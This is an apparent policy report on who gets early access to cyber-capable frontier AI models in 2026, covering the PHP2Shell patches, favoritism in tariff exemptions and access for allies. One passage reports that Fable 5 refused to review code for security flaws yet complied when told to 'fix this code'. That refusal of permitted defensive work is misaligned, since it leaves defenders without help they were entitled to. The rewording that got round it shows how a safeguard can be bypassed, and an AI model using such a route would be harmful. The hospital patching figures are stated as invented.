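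*PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the foundation also accused Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo by shipping fixes early. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up. Amazon's finding makes Lorenc's decision look somewhat better in hindsight, whether or not he knew of it. Either way, a trusted company may decide to protect its own customers at everyone else's expense, and vetting it for honesty would not prevent that.

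It isn't clear how the October 17 attacker learned of the flaw. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks the attacker either stole the details or found the flaw independently. Independent discovery is quite plausible, since Calif and OpenAI had found the same cause on the same day and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on August 24. When several teams can find a flaw within two weeks, a vendor shouldn't assume that nobody else will find it for ten weeks.

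Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). But the wave of break-ins that many people expected did not come. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity soon after the release, but most of it seems to have achieved little. Wiz had seen only a limited number of attempts by late October. In the worst known case, the security company Dream found signs of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment affiliated with the US government.

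Whittaker attributes the mild outcome to the early patching of big hosts but also to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. On a busy server, other visitors' requests tend to disrupt the attack. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The mild outcome is therefore weak evidence that the head start worked. Stronger evidence is that the maintainers had a tested fix ready when the news got out. If the October 17 attacker had found the flaw while the team was still debating what to do, website owners might have had to keep their sites offline for weeks.

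### The research case for differential access

Researchers made the case for favoring defenders before Anthropic or OpenAI had a program for it. *Asymmetry by Design*, published in May 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, describes three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous models. *Promote Access* spreads low-risk tools as widely as possible and encourages important defenders to adopt them. *Manage Access* controls who gets medium-risk capabilities and gives some defenders priority. *Deny by Default* keeps the most dangerous capabilities from almost everyone, but lets selected defenders prepare for when attackers have similar capabilities.

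A developer could use all three at once. The hospital vendor might use a public model to check its code for common mistakes, apply for a restricted model to prove that a flaw is real, and have no access to one that can attack a whole hospital network by itself.

The institute based its proposal on reasoning about incentives and timing and did not test it experimentally. The company programs of 2026 are the first substantial trial, and the institute's researchers have mixed views of them. In Lawfare, they argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for using access to protect the organizations that need protection most. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call the programs important but limited in scope.

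Their criticism fits the evidence on patching, since defenders with access to a restricted model still need programmers to repair flaws and technicians to install the updates at places such as rural hospitals.

### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented, except for one median from Moody's. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software of 1,000 hospitals, and 600 of them use software from partners with early access. The partners have patches ready on the first day. After *t* days, the share of those 600 hospitals that have installed the patches is 1 − e^(−t/45). Installation starts quickly and then slows, and half of the 600 have finished after 31 days.

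If attackers get the model on day 30, when the developer releases it to everyone, 292 of the 600 hospitals (49%) will have installed the patches by then. That is 29% of all 1,000 hospitals.

Suppose a rival releases a comparable model on day 10. Only 120 of the 600 hospitals (20%) are ready by then, or 12% of the total. The first developer cannot recover the lost time by keeping its own model restricted for another 20 days, or even another year.

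| Change to the example | Hospitals protected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No change | 292 |
| Attackers get a rival model on day 10 | 120 |
| Partners need 14 days to write patches | 180 |
| Half the hospitals take more than 87 days to install, as in Moody's data | 128 |
| Partners need 14 days, and attackers get a rival model on day 10 | 0 |

The developer might invite more partners to reach more hospitals, but each partner could leak the model. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of doing so during the 30 days, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* partners is then 1 − 0.995^n, which is 22% for 50 partners and 45% for 120.

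If adding 70 partners to the first 50 raises the number of hospitals reached from 600 to 750, the program protects 365 hospitals instead of 292, as long as nothing leaks. But if any leak would give attackers the model on day 10, the program protects an average of 254 hospitals with 50 partners and 268 with 120, so expanding adds 14 hospitals rather than 73. The gain would be larger if the new partners had better security than the first 50, or if they served hospitals that nobody else could reach.

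The example overstates the danger of leaks, since the forum group that used Mythos Preview in April reportedly wasn't hacking anyone. It also oversimplifies the risk to hospitals, because an unpatched hospital may still have a firewall that blocks the attack, or attackers may never target it. But the example shows that writing and installing patches faster can help more than restricting access for longer, particularly when the developer can't control its rivals.

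### The security experts' letter

More than 80 security professionals, led by Alex Stamos, signed an open letter calling the government's June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reckless, according to Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. They argued that comparable capability already existed elsewhere, so the suspension took tools away from defenders without removing the danger. R Street, a free-market think tank, reported that a researcher who had seen the findings behind the order called the suspension an "own goal" for national defense.

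Someone who supports early access for defenders can agree with most of this. The suspension shut out Glasswing's members along with everyone else for two weeks or more, instead of giving them a head start. Krikorian wanted the government to state a threshold, give its reasons in writing and let companies contest the decision. The government could do all three and still give some users access first.

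The letter's claim about comparable capability is harder for supporters of early access to answer. If attackers could already do as much with GPT-5.5, restricting Mythos 5 to a short list gave the people on it little advantage. AISI's results partly support the claim. GPT-5.5 completed the first network attack half as often as the newer Mythos Preview, but an attacker who fails can try again. An attacker using GPT-5.5 would still have had to get around its cyber safeguards first, which Mythos 5 lacked.

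Krikorian also argues that openness has consistently favored defenders, because they are more numerous and better coordinated than attackers. The PHP case only partly supports this. Defenders coordinated well for two months, but they did so by keeping the flaw secret and telling the biggest hosts first.

R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* takes the objection further and argues that there are better strategies than ranking who gets the leading tools, because security still depends mainly on finding and patching flaws. It seems right that the effort should go there, but a developer can pay for more maintainers and also give defenders a month's head start.

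### Small operators

For a small clinic, whether any of AI's defensive benefit reaches it matters more than whether AI favors attackers or defenders overall. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an attacker can use the same method on many weak targets, whereas each defender has to make it work in its own messy environment. Small firms, volunteer maintainers and local governments may lack the tools and staff to do so.

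Supporters can reply that a small operator needs the vendor's patch, not the model. Big web hosts installed the PHP2Shell patches for many small websites, sometimes without the owners doing anything.

This works less well for those who run their own servers or old software. The October patches covered PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, but the leaked post claimed that the flaws went back to PHP 5, which came out in 2004. A clinic with a website on PHP 7 therefore had to upgrade, which can break the site and may require a programmer the clinic doesn't have. Many servers were running outdated versions when the patches came out, according to Arghire. Their owners learned about the flaws at the same time as attackers did, so the release of the patches may have put them in more danger.

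### How quickly open-weight models catch up

A capable open-weight model can permanently end defenders' head start. In the week of the June suspension, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive license. Krikorian cites it and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as signs that the capability was no longer confined to one American model, though he concedes that neither is proof that other models have matched Mythos.

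If the best open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind the frontier, as in AISI's mid-2026 comparison, a model like Mythos Preview would have become available for attackers to download between August and early November 2026. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China either to have such models already or to develop them in slightly less than a year.

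AI is also improving quickly, so a lag of a few months can matter a lot. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. An attacker whose model is five months behind may be able to complete tasks only about half as long as the newest models can. But software that isn't updated doesn't get harder to attack. If nobody has installed the patch for a login flaw that Mythos Preview could find in April, an open-weight model of the same ability can find it just as easily in October.

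Four to seven months is long enough for defenders to find a flaw, patch it and install the patch, though not for every flaw. If a vendor writes a patch in two weeks and its customers take a median of 87 days to install it, half of them are protected about 100 days after the vendor finds the flaw. To meet a four-month deadline, the vendor would have to find the flaw within about three weeks of getting access. PHP's maintainers took 71 days to write their patch. With the same median installation time, half of the servers would be protected after 158 days, which is too late for a four-month gap but early enough for a six-month one.

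## Can the choice be kept free of favoritism and capture?

Early access has commercial value as well as safety benefits, so whoever chooses the recipients has something valuable to give away. No one has published evidence that officials used early access to help friends or hurt opponents. But the US government has granted other valuable exceptions case by case, and researchers and auditors have studied how it chose who received them.

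### What a place on the list is worth

Suppose two vendors sell patient-records systems, and only one gets a new model six weeks early. That vendor can fix its login flaw while its rival's remains. It can also tell hospitals that it has checked its code with a model the rival can't use, which is a good sales argument even if nobody attacks either system.

The first vendor can also build products sooner. If the new model can reliably summarize a patient's history and older ones couldn't, the vendor can have that feature ready on the day of general release, when its rival is just starting. Legion LegalTech complained of this kind of harm in June, saying it could not recover ground lost to competitors.

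Early users also learn things before the public does. When news of the AI companies' cryptography findings broke in December, the price of Bitcoin plunged, and anyone who had known a day earlier could have sold first. Google and Microsoft build their own models, so early access to Anthropic's lets them see what a rival has achieved. And a vendor's customers may take "trusted partner" as an official endorsement.

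Nobody seems to have estimated the monetary value of early access. It must depend on how long others have to wait and how much better the new model is than those already available. Two weeks of early access to GPT-5.6 Terra can't have been worth much, because it performed about as well as a model already on sale. Access to Mythos 5.2 has no planned end date and is worth far more to a security firm whose competitors lack it.

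### Four ways the choice could go wrong

Officials could put a vendor on the list because its owner donated to the president's party. They could also keep a vendor off because its chief executive had criticized them, or hold back the models of a developer they were angry with, which would also hurt that developer's customers. Punishment is more likely than favoritism to become public, because a company that benefits has no reason to complain. A punished company may sue, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label.

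*Capture* occurs when a public decision process comes to serve the firms it deals with instead of the public, and it doesn't require corruption. If officials ask large software companies how to define a trusted partner, the companies may sincerely recommend something they already have, such as a security team on duty around the clock. The requirement is reasonable, but a vendor with ten programmers can't meet it.

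Officials could also use access to bargain with developers, for example by approving a developer's partners only if the developer gives agencies a discount or drops a restriction on military use. They may believe that this serves the public, but a partner's access would then depend on that bargain rather than on how well the partner would use the model.

### Campaign donations and tariff exemptions

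The best evidence on political favoritism in similar decisions comes from tariff exemptions. In July 2018 the first Trump administration began taxing Chinese imports, and by September 2019 the tariffs covered almost all of the roughly $550 billion in annual imports from China. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exempt a product, and USTR alone decided. It was supposed to be more likely to approve a request if the tariff would severely harm American interests, if the product was available only from China, or if it was not strategically important to China.

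Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether a company's politics affected its chances. From government websites, they collected 7,015 requests by publicly traded companies with complete data. USTR approved 1,022 of them, or 14.6%. For each company, they measured lobbying expenses and the donations of its political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees and gives it to candidates. They used figures from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so companies could hardly have donated to escape them.

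When a company's donations to Republicans were one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies), its chance of approval rose by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered its chance by 3.40 points. Each change is about a quarter of the average chance of approval, which was 14.6%.

The penalty for donating to Democrats is the most telling result. Lobbying could help a company for legitimate reasons, because lobbyists can give officials useful facts about a product. But a donation to a Democrat seems unlikely to weaken the factual case for exempting a grill part. Companies whose lobbyists had worked for the Trump administration, or later did, also had better chances, though donors to the president's inauguration did not.

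Donors might have differed from other companies in ways that justified an exemption, so Fotak and colleagues repeated the analysis without companies from solidly Republican states, and then without the industries that give most to Republicans. They also accounted for each company's number of employees. The effects of donations persisted in all of these tests. The effect of lobbying was less robust, and lost statistical significance when they controlled for differences between states. Applications that met the official criteria also did better, so the process wasn't purely political.

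An approval raised the market value of the median company by about $51 million. In a smaller sample of companies that had made donations, the share price rose about 2% after an approval that the company's donations had made unlikely, and did not change significantly after one they had made likely. Investors apparently already knew that donations affected the chance of approval.

The study covers only one administration, and it can't detect private conversations. But the president who led that administration also leads the one now helping to choose early users. Companies may be even more tempted to use politics to seek early access than to seek a tariff exemption. An exemption covered every importer of the product, including the applicant's rivals, while a place on an early-access list is valuable partly because rivals don't have one.

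### What auditors found in the tariff files

Fotak and colleagues ran a similar test on exemptions from tariffs on steel and aluminum, which the Commerce Department handled.

| | Chinese goods | Steel and aluminum |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | USTR | Commerce, after consulting other agencies |
| Independent oversight | Little | Commerce's inspector general |
| Requests analyzed | 7,015 | 14,671 |
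| Share approved | 14.6% | About 89% |
| Effect of political donations | Republican donors did better, Democratic donors worse | None found |

They attribute the difference to better oversight and transparency. This is plausible, but Commerce approved nearly nine in ten of the steel and aluminum requests they studied, so its officials had less opportunity to play favorites. Early access is more like the process for Chinese goods, with many applicants and few places.

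In the steel process, American metal producers could object to a request. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) describes how officials reconsidered several approved requests after an objector asked them to, although the rules allowed no appeals. The Bureau of Industry and Security also changed an internal criterion within days of hearing from an objector. The auditors examined more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested companies and found no official record of the subjects discussed in any of them. They reported an appearance of improper influence but did not claim to have proved it, and they had no evidence that officials withdrew any of the reconsidered approvals.

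A later audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), tested 115 requests that had drawn objections. In 47 of them, Commerce staff recommended denial even though the objector had not provided all the required information. In some cases it wasn't clear that the objector had the capacity to make the product. Requests with objections took 270 days on average, against a target of 106.

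Party donors therefore gained nothing measurable from the steel process, but established American producers could block other companies' requests without proving their case. The tariffs were meant to protect those producers, so some favoritism toward them was intentional. Even so, a process can be free of partisan bias and still favor incumbents. BIS, which ran the steel process, also administers the export controls that officials used against Fable 5.

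Auditors learned less about the process for Chinese goods. According to GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021), USTR received about 53,000 requests and denied 87% of them. GAO read 16 case files and found that reviewers had handled similar situations inconsistently and that one file lacked documents explaining the final decision. USTR finished writing down its procedures in February 2022, more than a year after the period GAO studied. GAO was not looking for favoritism, and 16 files is a small sample, but without recorded reasons an auditor can't tell whether a decision was political or careless.

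### A share of revenue for an export license

In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling certain AI chips to China, citing national security. In July the companies announced that Washington would let them resume. In August they agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China as part of a deal for export licenses (Lowenkron and Sasso, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, 2025). President Trump confirmed the terms and said he had originally wanted 20% (AP, *US will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales*, 2025).

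The 2018 export control act prohibits the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, asked the administration what legal authority it had for the deal.

In December 2025 Trump announced a similar arrangement for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, with a payment of 25%. This time the government collected the money as an import tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan, and a new rule requires a US laboratory to test them before they go to China, so the tariff applies when they arrive for the test.

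The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it debatable whether this is legal. The tariff exempts chips for so many domestic uses that it may apply mainly to those bound for China, which would make it look like a license fee. Its defenders could reply that Nvidia would avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, which the government wants. Companies have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse the licenses if they won, so a court may never decide.

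The money goes to the government, not to an official or a party, so this isn't bribery in the ordinary sense. But a payment doesn't make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military, so it didn't help if the chips were dangerous, and the companies shouldn't have had to pay if they were safe to sell. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, some former officials raised a similar concern about trading security decisions for revenue. Charging for close calls would give officials a reason to treat more decisions as close calls, even if many security decisions are and the public deserves something in return for accepting a small risk.

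A developer whose release depended on a side deal would be in the same position as Nvidia, because it could lose the approval by going to court. The closest example so far is the return of Fable 5, for which Anthropic promised the government earlier access, staff and computing capacity for its research. Those promises are much easier to defend than a share of revenue because they mostly concerned safety testing. No public account describes officials asking for money in return for approving an early user.

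### Who has read the framework

The August framework for covered models is still unpublished, which creates an opportunity for all four kinds of abuse. The companies due to learn its details included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of its conversations.

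Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were also among the first users of Mythos Preview. So they may know the rules for a list they are obvious candidates for, while smaller companies that want a place on it do not. The White House briefed companies on a framework it had already completed, which is less worrying than letting them write it, but outsiders don't know whether the companies influenced the drafts. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that there was "no visibility" into who was helping to shape the framework.

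The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a coalition of 28 organizations that wrote to Trump on September 9, asking him to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The coalition accepted that he might have good reasons to withhold some portions. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and R Street on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left.

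The coalition warned that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies might "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models, but it did not allege that capture had happened. It also argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes AI legislation. The coalition's members want very different amounts of regulation, so their agreement on publishing the framework is unlikely to be a disguised argument for stricter or looser rules.

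The Cato Institute made a related argument in August. When officials decide in secret whether to approve a model, people can suspect that they approved it because of cronyism or the company's political standing, or that they blocked it, as they did with Fable 5, because of a grudge. Secrecy therefore hurts honest officials too, because they can't show that an unpopular decision was fair.

Critics who usually worry more about China than about overregulation also objected. Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune (2026). *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, granted that the administration had good intentions but argued that it was slowing competition. In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information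 Act to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it.

### Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon

Of these risks, punishment of a critic has the strongest evidence, because a federal judge has ruled that the Pentagon's supply-chain label for Anthropic was retaliation. But the ruling concerns a developer, not the choice of early users. The Pentagon applied the label after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*, OpenAI and Google accepted those terms, though both say their deals respect the limits Anthropic wanted on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

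While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, agencies across the government were asking for Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency was already using it. In April the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One of Axios's sources described the effort to work around the label as a way to "save face and bring em back in". It is hard to believe that officials considered Anthropic's software a serious security risk when they were so eager to use the newest version.

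In an essay for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Elly Rostoum argues that the administration increases the pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request. She cites the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an example. The White House called that order "a last resort", while Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum. Anthropic showed the research behind the order to the security expert Katie Moussouris. In that research, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security flaws, but complied when the researchers told it to "fix this code". Moussouris concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. If the security case for the order was weak, there is more reason to look for another motive.

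Other facts don't fit a campaign of punishment. Officials had worked with Anthropic on expanding Project Glasswing shortly before the order, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. They also asked OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received an order. But GPT-5.6 wasn't yet public and nobody had reported a hole in its safeguards, so there were other reasons to treat the two companies differently.

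Amazon's role is also ambiguous. It raised the concern that led to the order, and it competes with Anthropic, so it might seem to have used officials against a rival. But it also invests in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so the shutdown probably cost it money.

The Pentagon ruling still matters for early access because it shows that at least some officials were willing to use a national security power against a company over what it had said. Selecting trusted partners gives officials another such power, with fewer written rules.

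### No documented case, and few ways to find one

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that officials added an organization to an early-access list, or kept one off, for political reasons. The secret framework, the private briefings and the value of a place on the list show only that officials could do so. The best-documented self-interest is the government's concern for its own computing capacity. In April, officials opposed access for about 70 more organizations partly because they feared that agencies would have less of it.

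The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the records that might contain it are secret. Fotak and colleagues could study tariff exemptions because the government had posted the applications and decisions online. No similar records are public for the GPT-5.6 preview.

Even complete records might not reveal a moderate bias. Suppose 100 companies apply for early access, half of them are Republican donors, and each has the same 14.6% chance of success. Nearly half the time, luck alone would produce a gap of six percentage points or more between donors and the rest. That gap is larger than the effects in the tariff study, which took thousands of applications to detect. To detect bias in a short list, someone would have to read the reasons for individual decisions.

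### Which secrets can officials justify?

Officials know things that AI companies don't. Anthropic can check an applicant's passport and company registration, but the NSA may know that foreign hackers are inside the applicant's network or that its owner is a front for a foreign government. This is a good reason to give officials a say and to let them keep the evidence secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the criterion. A spy would learn nothing useful from a published rule that applicants must be free of foreign control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security already takes much the same approach when it denies export licenses, keeping evidence secret but making the criteria public.

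Keeping the cyber benchmark secret is also easy to defend. Secrecy makes the test harder to game and may keep a foreign government from learning which attacks American officials fear most. But the benchmark determines only which models the framework covers, not who gets early access to them.

The Cato Institute takes a similar position. It accepts secrecy about details that could help an attacker, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. It may be slightly too confident about the criteria, since a detailed enough description of them would reveal much of the test.

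In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation compared AI to banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison also supports some secrecy, because American bank regulators publish their rules but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

Deciding whether to publish the names of early users is harder. Hackers could use the names to choose whose accounts to steal, but the names are also what outsiders would most need to notice favoritism. Anthropic named eleven partners in April, so it evidently thought the danger was acceptable for large companies with strong security. The risk may be greater for a small vendor. Officials could at least tell Congress or an inspector general privately who is on the list.

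The administration's defenders can also point out that companies play favorites. Before the government stepped in, Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access lists often included major enterprise customers, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*. Officials who cared about rural hospitals might well choose better. This supports giving the government a role, but it doesn't support keeping the criteria secret, because then nobody can check whether officials do choose better.

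Favoritism by officials could also do more damage than favoritism by AI developers. A hospital vendor that Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI, but an official objection might shut it out of both companies' models. The companies that AI developers most want as customers also tend to have lobbyists in Washington, so officials might add to their advantage.

Publishing criteria makes it easier for applicants to tell officials what they want to hear. Anthropic still publishes detailed requirements for its security program, and guards against tailored answers by asking for evidence such as accreditations and background checks.

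Publication, though, may achieve less than the coalition hopes. USTR published its criteria, the applications and its decisions, yet Fotak and colleagues found that Republican donors still did better. Investors seem to have noticed at the time. If the White House released the framework, the hospital vendor could see whether it qualified, and researchers could look for bias. But officials could still bend the published rules unless they had to write down their reasons and let someone independent read them.

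## What does the choice mean for allies and other countries?

The leading closed models are American, but they can find flaws in software used around the world. A hospital in Lyon may use the same operating system and database as one in Ohio. When an American company or the US government decides who gets a new model first, the decision affects how soon anyone checks code that foreign hospitals, banks and utilities depend on. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said Mythos was "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

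### A flaw that American and European utilities share

Suppose 300 American and 300 European water utilities control their pumps with the same program, and a new model can find a flaw in it. Only American organizations get the model at first, and everyone else waits 90 days, about as long as the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited for Mythos. Attackers get a comparable open-weight model on day 120, the short end of the gap the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured. The program's vendor needs 14 days with the model to find the flaw and write a patch, and half the utilities install it within 87 days, the median in Moody's data.

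| Who makes the program | Patch ready | Utilities protected when attacks start |
|---|---|---|
| An American vendor | Day 14 | 57% |
| A German vendor that waits for access | Day 104 | 12% |
| A German vendor that an American utility warns on day 20 | Day 34 | 50% |

These shares are the same for American and European utilities because both depend on the vendor. If the vendor is German, limiting early access to Americans leaves most American utilities exposed too.

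The last row shows how much a warning can help a vendor without access to the model. An American utility with access finds the flaw and tells the vendor. But the utility needs staff who can find such flaws, and it isn't clear how readily the US clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would pass these reports to foreign companies.

Many utilities have also written some of their own software, which is a harder case than a shared program. Nobody on an American list has a reason to check a Spanish utility's code, so the utility has to wait the full 90 days to check it with the new model, whatever the shared program's vendor does.

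### Which foreign organizations got in

The roughly 150 organizations that joined Project Glasswing in June 2026 were based in countries that included Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, eight countries in continental Europe, and India, Japan and South Korea, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. The Financial Times reported the locations, citing one person familiar with the matter. None of these 15 countries is in Africa or Latin America, though Anthropic put the total at "more than 15". Anthropic also said that most of the new members provide critical infrastructure to many other countries.

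TechCrunch's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries* names Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom as South Korean members. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips for computers worldwide, so Americans benefit if the two companies' code is secure.

The Indian, Japanese and other foreign members had joined to use Mythos Preview, but they had a harder time getting its successor, Mythos 5. On June 26, two weeks into the suspension, more than 100 companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5, all of them American, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The export controls ended four days later, but Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners, so foreign defenders had to wait for officials to agree.

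It isn't public whether any of the roughly 20 customers in the GPT-5.6 preview were foreign.

### Britain's testers lose access and get it back

Foreign governments have mostly sought access to test models rather than to use them early. AISI tested Mythos Preview when most of the model's users were American, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. AISI also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model's release.

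In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organizations only. It also did not give Britain's AISI a new model to test before release, for the first time. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week. Britain's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", as Jones reported on September 9.

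On September 24, Politico reported that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems first because "they're American companies".

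The official also said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". That could be true even though AISI had tested Astra, since Astra had gone through an American review too. The policy makes more sense for some models than others. Mythos 5.1 has dangerous abilities that the public version lacks, so US agencies might reasonably want time to prepare. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, which the companies had launched on September 22. Keeping a model from an ally's testers protects very little once it is on sale.

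The White House dropped the request within weeks, the Telegraph reported on October 11. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On that account, Britain regained access because a minister persuaded the White House, and it could lose access if the White House is persuaded to change course again.

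Butcher reports that the British government plans to use frontier AI to defend its own departments against cyberattacks. For that it would need early access to use the models, not just to test them. Otherwise it would have to rely on the versions that everyone can buy.

### Why the EU's cybersecurity agency waited three months

Several things delayed the EU agency's access to Mythos. Anthropic met the European Commission in San Francisco on May 29 and then offered ENISA access. News reports in June listed the agency among the model's users, but an ENISA official said it did not have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. Heise reported that the two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used it.

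Mythos 5 came out eleven days after the Commission met Anthropic, and the suspension followed three days later. On September 10 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* points out that Mythos 5.1 was already out by then and that ENISA did not have it. Washington caused part of this delay, but the EU also needed time to prepare. A government that has its secure systems and contract terms ready before the next model appears could shorten the wait.

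### Can a foreign government be a trusted partner?

In mid-June, while both models were offline, leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies met in Evian, France. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that the leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Much of that discussion was with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the opening dinner. One source said the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. RUSI reports that the leaders' meeting with AI executives at the summit produced nothing conclusive.

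The August framework is secret, so it did not publicly settle the question of access for allies and other countries. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 shows that a foreign public body can at least test a restricted model, but not that ENISA is a trusted partner under the executive order or that it could expect the next model at the same time as an American agency.

### Did Washington use a kill switch?

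European politicians took the June suspension as proof that relying on American models is dangerous. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Fried reports in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a French government advisory council called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch". Elly Rostoum concludes in her essay for CEPA that access to AI is now a tool of US foreign policy that Washington can use alone, leaving others without meaningful recourse.

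Théodore Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, agrees that the dependence is real but does not think the order was aimed at Europe. He points out in *The Anthropic episode* that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When they turned to the law, export control was the only tool that worked immediately, and it applies to foreigners. Americans then lost both models too, which would be an odd result for a policy meant to cut off Europe.

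Christakis considers nationality a poor guide to danger, because the order covered a French engineer protecting a power grid but not an American criminal. He also criticizes the secrecy and the lack of notice to allies. But he argues that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act if someone had credibly warned them of a dangerous bypass.

He is probably right about June 12, but later decisions fit his account less well. The June 26 letter exempted a list of named organizations, and Commerce could have included German or Japanese ones. In September nobody was rushing to contain a bypass, yet officials still wanted American review first because the companies were American. These choices suggest a policy of serving Americans first, which is different from a policy of harming allies. Many governments would do the same with their own companies' models, but a German water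 company would wait just as long for access under either policy. Rostoum's conclusion doesn't depend on hostile intent anyway, since a hospital that loses a tool overnight is no better off if the loss was accidental.

The next order could also come closer to a real kill switch. After the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A similar order might therefore not affect American customers, so officials would hear fewer complaints at home and have less reason to end it within weeks.

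Excluding allies also does little to keep models from the most capable adversaries. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, a hostile intelligence service might get a model before a Belgian hospital vendor does.

### What the European Union can demand

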